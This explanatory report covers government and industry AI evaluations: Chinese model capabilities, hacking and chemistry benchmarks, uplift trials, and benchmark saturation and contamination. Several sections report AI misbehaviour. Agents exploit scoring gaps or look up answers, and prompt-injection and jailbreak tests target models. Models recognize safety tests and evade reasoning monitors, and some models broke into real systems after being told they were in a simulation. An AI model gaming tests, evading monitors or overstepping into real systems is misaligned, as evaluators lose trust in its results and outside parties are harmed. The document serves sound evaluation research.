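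The test of political narratives covers only those of the Chinese Communist Party, because the AI Action Plan called for that. A model could score perfectly on it and still be biased toward another government. Results also depend heavily on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking echoed about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these figures aren't comparable with those from September.

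CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. That is fair for most of the table, but Kimi gained 14 points on CVE-Bench. Few people were using the model yet. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

### Eight months behind

By spring 2026 CAISI was summing up each model's results in a single number. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its evaluation on May 1. It used the same kind of equation as NIST's statistical report, based on a model's ability and each task's difficulty, and fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

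odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so it concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

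The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 narrowly beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and on one of its two science tests. It lost by 14 to 17 points on three others:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 difficult hacking puzzles (32% against 46%)
- PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language (44% against 60%)
- ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%)

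CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to any suggestion that it picked the tests where DeepSeek did badly. It also kept the PortBench tasks private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on them and agents couldn't look up the answers. These precautions give CAISI's result more weight than the developer's.

The eight-month figure is still less certain than it looks. CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test listed for abstract reasoning, so it may have counted as much as all the mathematics tests combined. Giving mathematics more weight would shrink the lag. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and only a limited group can access the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used.

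The new evaluation reversed the finding on cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar public scores and prices. It counted only tasks that both models solved, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. DeepSeek's advantage may come partly from its lower price for cached input, which is text that a model has already processed. An agent sends its history back to the model at every step, and DeepSeek charged about 1.5 cents per million cached tokens, while OpenAI charged 7.5 cents.

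### GLM-5.2 and the effect of settings

CAISI's fullest recent report is on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old. These are some of the scores, in percent:

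| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | not tested | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

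The last two rows barely separate the models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 had standard errors of about five points each, so the two-point difference between them is too small to show which is better. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. PortBench gives little support for that, because even the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers under its own control. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower, a difference larger than most of the gaps between the models in mathematics.

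Agents had a budget of "weighted tokens", which count each kind of text roughly by what it costs:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct tokens and rereads its history until its total input reaches 10 million uses 300,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens. The limit was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Equal budgets make the comparison fair in one sense, but a model that works at length may run out before it finishes. Every model also used the same simple scaffold, which may suit some better than others. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices. Reproducing a developer's score on written science questions doesn't rule out these problems, because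 those questions don't involve an agent.

CAISI tested the American models in two configurations. For the ability tests, it switched off the separate filters that companies place around their models, because it wanted to measure the most each model could do. For the security tests, it left the filters on, as they are for the public. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in both cases, since anyone who downloads it gets the model alone. The security tests are therefore a realistic comparison of what people can use, but not of how well each company trained its model to behave, because an American model's filters may be partly responsible for its good result.

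GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the most effective attack on each model before the final test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that develops new attacks by trying many variants and building on the ones that work. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. Its results are a good reason to apply the 2025 hijacking findings only to DeepSeek's models of that year, though many readers probably concluded that Chinese models in general are easy to hijack.

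GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack on a software flaw without mentioning harm to anyone. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards. All these results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove its tendency to refuse.

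### Kimi K3 and simulated attacks

The center's latest published evaluation covers Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release and before its weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The scoring program checks for 16 milestones, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 reached 32% of the milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

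The institutes also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also has no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. The result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes complete an attack on a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a way in, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-defended one.

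The institutes didn't name the American models they compared Kimi K3 with. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives those models' average as 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, the best named model in the GLM-5.2 report had scored 57.2% on ExploitBench. Either the unnamed group includes much stronger models or the test had changed. GLM-5.2's own score had also gone from 21.4% to 24% without explanation. Readers can't work out how many months behind Kimi K3 was without knowing which models it was compared with.

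Other evaluators got more impressive results from different tests. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 performed strongly on limited technical tasks and was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. This doesn't contradict the government's result, since a model can be very good at hacking and still be well behind the best models.

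The gap didn't last long. In December 2026 Britain's institute found that a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each successful attack cost about $42. The scores aren't comparable with July's because the networks were new, but the earlier assessment of "significantly below" was badly out of date by then.

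### Chemistry questions with two uses

A model's hacking skill is easier to test than its chemistry skill, because an evaluator can let the model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. Evaluators can't safely let a model help make a toxic agent, so they test chemistry mostly by asking the model questions.

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. A legitimate chemist might ask these questions, but the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks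 mostly used openly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally got around 50% right, and the best got about 67%. The models' judgments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Models did not refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, as Scale had expected them to. Even when a model recognized that a question had a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway. This is probably the most useful result for developers, because it suggests that making a model better at spotting dangerous questions won't change much unless they also change how it responds to them.

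Scale has withheld the data. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that are new to them. Another reason to withhold at least some of the chemistry material is that expert questions and correct answers on hazardous synthesis could help someone do harm. But without the data, outside chemists can't check whether the answers are right or the severity ratings are sensible.

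Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model. Measuring that requires testing people, because a model's score of 67% doesn't show how much it would help them. If a procedure had ten steps and a model got each one right 67% of the time, independently, a novice who followed it blindly would get through all ten about 2% of the time. A trained chemist might notice and fix the mistakes, but would also need less help.

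### Tests with users in them

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has included people in its ARIA program, which NIST says is meant to inform decisions about the positive and negative effects of using AI. ARIA's pilot tested whole applications in three everyday scenarios: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and giving travel information.

The pilot used three kinds of test. In model testing, testers check whether the application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, they try to make it break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users use it as they normally would. Trained annotators then read the conversations and answer set questions about them, and users fill in questionnaires about their experience.

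NIST combines the answers in a tree of scores that it calls the Contextual Robustness Index. Individual answers are at the bottom, each branch summarizes the ones below it, and a single score is at the top. An invented meal planner shows why the branches are worth keeping. Suppose it has to avoid nuts for users with an allergy, and every score runs from 0 to 1:

- Model testing: 0.95
- Red teaming: 0.60
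- Field testing: 0.70, the average of 0.50 from annotators and 0.90 from users

The average of the three is 0.75. A rival that scored 0.75 on every branch would have the same total, but the two products have very different problems. In the first product's field test, users were happy with the meal plans, but annotators considered half of them unsafe. A user with an allergy may not notice almond flour in a recipe, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the danger. The total also depends on each branch's weight, which NIST can't derive from the data. Someone has to decide how much a successful trick by a red teamer matters compared with a mistake in ordinary use.

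These field tests show what happens when people use an application, but not what would have happened without it. The same users might have found even worse recipes on the web.

### Measuring uplift

On November 24, 2026, NIST released the initial public draft of Special Publication 2400-801, on evaluating uplift, or what people can do with AI beyond what they can do without it. NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. Both helpful and harmful uplift matter to NIST because the AI Action Plan calls for it to help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, and because its security work depends on knowing whether a model makes an attacker more capable.

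The usual method is a randomized controlled trial, as in medicine. Suppose a heating company wants to know whether AI helps people find faults in broken boilers. On a benchmark of written cases, model A finds the fault 90% of the time and model B 70%. The company recruits 300 trainees and 300 experienced technicians. It divides each set at random into three groups of 100, one with manuals and web search, one with model A as well, and one with model B as well. Everyone gets an hour with a boiler that has a hidden fault. These are the shares who find it:

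| Participants | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Experienced technicians | 85% | 86% | 84% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but its uplift for trainees is 15 points and model B's is 30. The written cases include the pressure and temperature readings, whereas a trainee at a real boiler has to know which readings to take. Model A gives a long answer that relies on having those readings, while model B prompts the trainee for one reading at a time. Neither model helps the technicians much, because they know what to measure and find most faults without help. A model's uplift depends on who is using it and what they could already do, which a single benchmark score doesn't measure.

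The 95% margin of error for an uplift is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For trainees, this gives 30 points give or take 13 for model B, and 15 give or take 13 for model A. For technicians the margin is about 10 points, so the company can't tell whether either model helps them a little, harms them a little or does nothing. Detecting a five-point uplift reliably could take around 1,600 people in each group, which few organizations could afford.

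Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose rules for such trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They start from four kinds of validity that researchers in other fields already use. In the boiler trial, statistical validity depends on having enough people. Internal validity means that AI is the only relevant difference between the groups. Construct validity requires that finding a planted fault in an hour measures skill at repairs, and external validity concerns whether the result holds for other boilers, people and models. They add a fifth principle, that trials should be transparent and repeatable, and turn the five into 33 guidelines, each with a rationale and instructions.

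Internal validity is easy to lose. If the group without AI had no web search either, the measured benefit of the models would include help that any search engine could give. If 20 of the trainees with model B never open it, dropping them from the analysis could make the groups no longer comparable, because they may be the most confident trainees. It is safer to count everyone in the group to which they were assigned. The company should also choose its main outcome before it sees any data, since it could otherwise look at success, speed, cost and confidence and advertise whichever improved.

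Trials of harmful uplift are harder to design. Researchers can't ask novices to make a nerve agent, so they have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and how similar is a matter of judgment. They also have to decide how to express the result. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, they can report that the rate tripled or that it rose by only two percentage points. A boiler company could ignore a gain of that size, but two more successes in every hundred attempts to make a weapon might matter a great deal. A trial with 100 people in each group would probably miss that difference.

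These trials are also slow. The boiler company can run its written cases on a new model overnight, but it would have to recruit another hundred trainees for each group to measure that model's uplift.

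## Why a benchmark stops giving useful answers

Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model, so evaluators will keep using benchmarks for most comparisons. But a benchmark may be useful for only a year or two before leading models nearly master it or learn its answers. Some benchmarks also have faults that matter little until models become good enough to encounter them.

### Saturation

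In fall 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI began collecting questions for a test that would stay hard. The project's *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that models were already scoring over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The new test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

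Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, reported a best score of 8%. The organizers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so they had partly guaranteed a low first score. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Best score reported | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | Full set |
| By August 2026 | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) | 2,158 text-only questions |
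| October 2026 | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | HLE-Diamond, without tools |
| November 2026 | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | With tools |

The second and third scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the last from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. Progress was clearly fast, but the test conditions differ too much to treat the four scores as a single trend. A model with tools can calculate or look things up. The questions have also changed. Scale AI describes removing questions that a web search easily answered and replacing some from a backup pool.

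HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in its index of model ability on October 27. The top score on HLE-Diamond was 68%, which left 32 points for improvement, compared with 92 when the original launched, so it may not last as long. Its questions are also public.

A saturated test stops separating the best models because nearly all of them get nearly all the questions right. NIST's statistical report uses an equation that relates a model's ability to each question's difficulty. In that equation, the information one question gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.05 when it is 95%, so an evaluator would need about five times as many of the easier questions to measure the model's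 ability equally well.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was large relative to the noise in a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable, and the researchers called a benchmark saturated at 0.7 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that accounted for other features. Many benchmarks seem to saturate within their first two years, while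 some stay useful for much longer.

The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it sounds because it depends on how the index treats the size of a test. Five models in the center's GLM-5.2 report scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The formula gives these scores an index of 0.75, which counts as saturated. The usual formula for sampling error divides by n, the number of questions, but this one divides by √n. The researchers chose √n so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. Dividing by n would lower the index for GPQA-Diamond to 0.02. When the researchers divided by n for all 60 benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated hardly changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

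Larger tests had lower saturation in the study. This is partly due to the formula, which gives any given gap more weight when a test has more questions, but larger tests are still worth using because they do make small differences visible. Expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than others of similar age. Hiding the test data seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the question. Keeping the data private wouldn't stop models from getting better at the task anyway.

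Saturation is good news when a test is valid and every leading model passes it, because the models can do the task and evaluators can move on. Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA-Diamond "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation" when it dropped the test from its index in September. Scores can also bunch together well below full marks, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Five models stuck at 40% have not mastered the task, and a new training method may separate their scores again.

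A high average can also hide failures that a different scoring rule would reveal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores would have seen little difference between the models.

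### Contamination

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and code from the web, where people post benchmarks, discuss them and publish solutions. If some of a test's items end up in the training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Suppose that its true accuracy is p, that a share c of the items leaked, and that it gets leaked items right with probability m:

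observed score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, but a fifth of the test items leaked and it answers 95% of those correctly, its observed score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. Another model that had seen none of the items and had a true accuracy of 65% would score two points lower, despite being five points more accurate. Repeating the test would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

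A leak also raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. If a model with a true accuracy of 90% had seen the same items, its score would rise only to 91%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 30 points to 24. A contaminated benchmark therefore looks saturated sooner than it should.

An evaluator who knew c and m could calculate a model's true accuracy from its score, but developers rarely publish the information needed to determine them. If a model scores 67% and m is 95%, its true accuracy is 64% if one item in ten leaked and 55% if three in ten did.

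The most direct way to detect contamination is to see whether a model can recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version of this check. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task in SWE-bench Verified, including the reference solution, and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed about the task beyond what the question had supplied. A second judge then checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away in the strongest cases.

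The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in versions that don't reason at length before answering. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did so from little more than a task's ID number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI had first become suspicious because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description never clearly specified, and in its reasoning the model recalled the software release that had introduced that setting.

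Exact recitation is strong evidence that a model has seen an item, but failure to recite doesn't show that it hasn't. The model may have learned something useful from a solution without being able to repeat it, or the questioner may not have found the right prompt. Probing therefore gives only a minimum for the number of items seen. OpenAI also published examples instead of an estimate of how many tasks each model had seen, so nobody can use its results to find c in the formula or correct a published score.

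Leaderboard data can give a weaker hint that some submitters trained their models on material close to the test. Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that the submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. But that figure also covers every other difference in how submitters trained and documented their models, so it doesn't prove that any of them trained on such material.

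Preventing contamination is easier than detecting it. A benchmark's designers can password-protect its files or add a "canary string", a distinctive run of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from their training data. The canary works only if developers search for it, and it doesn't catch a blog post that explains the answer without including the string. Private data gives better protection, and 60% of the latest Artificial Analysis index depends on tests with private items or answers.

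### Faulty items

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model that is always right will score 95%. This does little harm while the best models score 50%, since most of their errors are real. Once the best models score close to 95%, the faulty questions can determine how they rank.

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items have wrong official answers, and that model A has a true accuracy of 99% and model B 95%. On the items with correct official answers, A earns about 94 points and B about 90. On the faulty items, A gives the right answer and gets no credit. If B saw the benchmark during training and learned the official wrong answers to four-fifths of the faulty items, it gains four points and finishes just ahead of A, even though it is less accurate.

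Coding benchmarks have a version of the same problem, because their answer key is a set of automatic checks on a program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, took real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass checks the model can't see. Many of those checks turned out to be unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems reviewed by three experts each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

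By February 2026, progress on the cleaned-up version had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. It took the 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

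- In 35.5%, the checks demanded details that the description didn't mention. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the checks covered extra features. One description asked for a single repair, but the checks came from a change that had made three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its other reason was contamination, and the two problems made each other worse. A model that has seen the original fix knows the unstated function name that the checks require, so it can pass a task that an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail.

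By the audit's figures, 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of those would score 83.6%. Yet in the center's GLM-5.2 report, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and Mythos Preview 89.6%. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 of the other problems, it would have had to pass about 30 of the faulty ones. The score alone doesn't show whether it guessed what the checks required from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or remembered the answers.

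Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". CAISI used it to evaluate GLM-5.2 months after OpenAI had stopped using it. The benchmark can probably still distinguish a model that scores 55% from one that scores 85%, but a lead of a few points near the top means little.

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's recommended replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of these tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer study. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken, which led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*),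 less than five months after making it.

If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored 80.3%. Some of the faults raise scores instead, because the checks are too lenient and pass incomplete fixes. The engineers found such checks in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. With faults of both kinds, an average can look reasonable even though individual results are unreliable, so subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct the score.

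Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers had written checks that were adequate for confirming one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. It also notes that better models make audits cheaper, since an agent can run the code and investigate each suspicious failure. But human reviewers should probably still make the final decision, because the agents missed many lenient checks.

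### Shortcuts

An agent can also pass a sound test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for such cases, and Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the center published the results in December 2025. In these cases, the agent either came across the solution, usually online, or met the scoring program's criteria without doing the task.

On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents succeeded in 0.3% of runs by finding the answer rather than working it out. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded that way in 0.1% of runs and by exploiting the scoring in another 0.2%. On the center's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack known software flaws, 4.8% of runs met the scoring condition without using the flaw in question.

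Shortcuts hardly matter at a rate of 0.3%, but they can at 4.8%. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7% on CVE-Bench in the center's 2025 comparison. If 4.8 points of a score like that came from shortcuts, about one in eight successes would not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. The rates are also lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. An average over many runs could also hide a model that takes shortcuts far more often than the rest.

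CAISI calls this behavior cheating, and its definition covers any solution that exploits a gap between a task's purpose and the way the evaluator built it, whatever the model intended. Some of the gaps were in the instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompt never told models not to look up solutions. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict and banned all outside research, including steps a human expert would normally take, such as reading the target program's source code.

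The center now runs coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved websites, because cutting them off from the internet completely would make the test less like real work and might understate what a model could do. It also advises evaluators to have several AI models read the transcripts and pass suspicious ones to a person. The AI reviewers became more accurate once the center gave them each task's intended solution. A run that breaks the stated rules should count as a failure, since otherwise models that ignore the rules have an advantage over those that follow them.

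CAISI also discovered that it had been giving agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators had not, so the two sets of scores came from different tests. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow access, and CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had published.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a safety test, and such recognition seems to be increasing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That weakens the usual measure of recognition, which counts how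 often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test.

A model's safety score could improve just because the model gets better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model breaks a certain rule in 4% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognizes half of the test cases, the evaluator will measure a violation rate of 2.5%. If the next version recognizes 80% of them and otherwise behaves the same way, the measured rate will fall to 1.6%. The developer could report that violations had dropped by more than a third, even though users would notice no change.

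The numbers in that example are invented, and the system card's finding doesn't provide real ones. More recognition doesn't necessarily mean a lower score, because a model may recognize a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Evaluators could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, an email in which someone begs the model to help hide a fraud is more likely to elicit misconduct than a routine invoice, and it is also more obviously staged.

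A better remedy is to make the test more realistic, for example by using records of real work instead of invented scenarios. This gets harder as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies. Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models that had been told they were in a simulation had broken into real outside systems.

### Testing the model and using the product

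Most evaluators send questions to a model through its developer's API, the connection that programmers use, but most people use a finished product, which may add hidden instructions, web search, filters and a memory of earlier conversations. Because of these additions, a benchmark score that is correct for the model can be a poor predictor of how the product performs.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured the difference for GPT-5.3 Instant, which was then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions on seven safety topics. They put each question to the API and to the ChatGPT website, with web search on and off, and repeated every combination three times. That produced 4,812 responses, all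 within one week. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Benchmark | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, search | ChatGPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search made the answers worse in every case. A likely reason is that these questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a web page can only distract the model. On SafetyBench, the API was 2.6 points better than the website without search but 3.8 points worse with it, and both differences were statistically significant. On BBQ, the gap between the API and the website was small enough to be chance.

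The instability of individual answers is more worrying than a difference of two or three points, which would not change many decisions. On BBQ with search on, ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to 21.2% of the questions over three identical attempts. Answers differed more often between the API and the website than between repeated attempts on either one, so randomness doesn't account for the whole difference. The API and the website also relied on different evidence. Only about 4% of the web pages cited in the text of their answers were cited by both.

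The study covers one model in one product, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. The researchers stayed logged out, so the study also doesn't measure the effect of memory or personal settings, which could make a product differ further from the bare model, particularly for someone who has used it for months.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the product, but a company can change its product at any time without changing the model's name. The bare model is easier to hold constant and better for comparing developers. Which one to test depends on the decision the results will inform. An agency that plans to give its staff a chatbot with search should test it with search, and test it again when the supplier changes something important.

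### A test that lasted

Some old tests remain useful. NIST's text retrieval collections do, even though there was a specific reason to expect them to fail. Pooling leaves some documents unjudged, and the scoring treats those documents as irrelevant, which could penalize newer systems.

Ellen Voorhees and Ian Soboroff of NIST and the computer scientist Jimmy Lin tested this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022). They ran three modern neural systems and two traditional ones on the collection from TREC-8, the 1999 conference. They also added some of that year's entries that had not contributed to the original pools, and asked assessors to judge the documents nobody had judged before.

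The new systems did find unjudged documents, but the great majority were irrelevant. The judgments from 1999 could still rank systems that used methods developed later. When the researchers ranked all the systems with the original judgments and again with the expanded set, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.99. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, so fewer than one pair of systems in 200 changed places.

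Several features of the collection probably helped. Many research groups had contributed to the pools with different kinds of systems, and the assessors had read far down each list, leaving few relevant documents for later systems to discover. A system's average score also depends on thousands of judgments, so misjudging one newspaper article would hardly change it. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, one unfair check fails an entire task. The assessors also judged whether a document met a person's need for information, which doesn't depend on how a search engine works.

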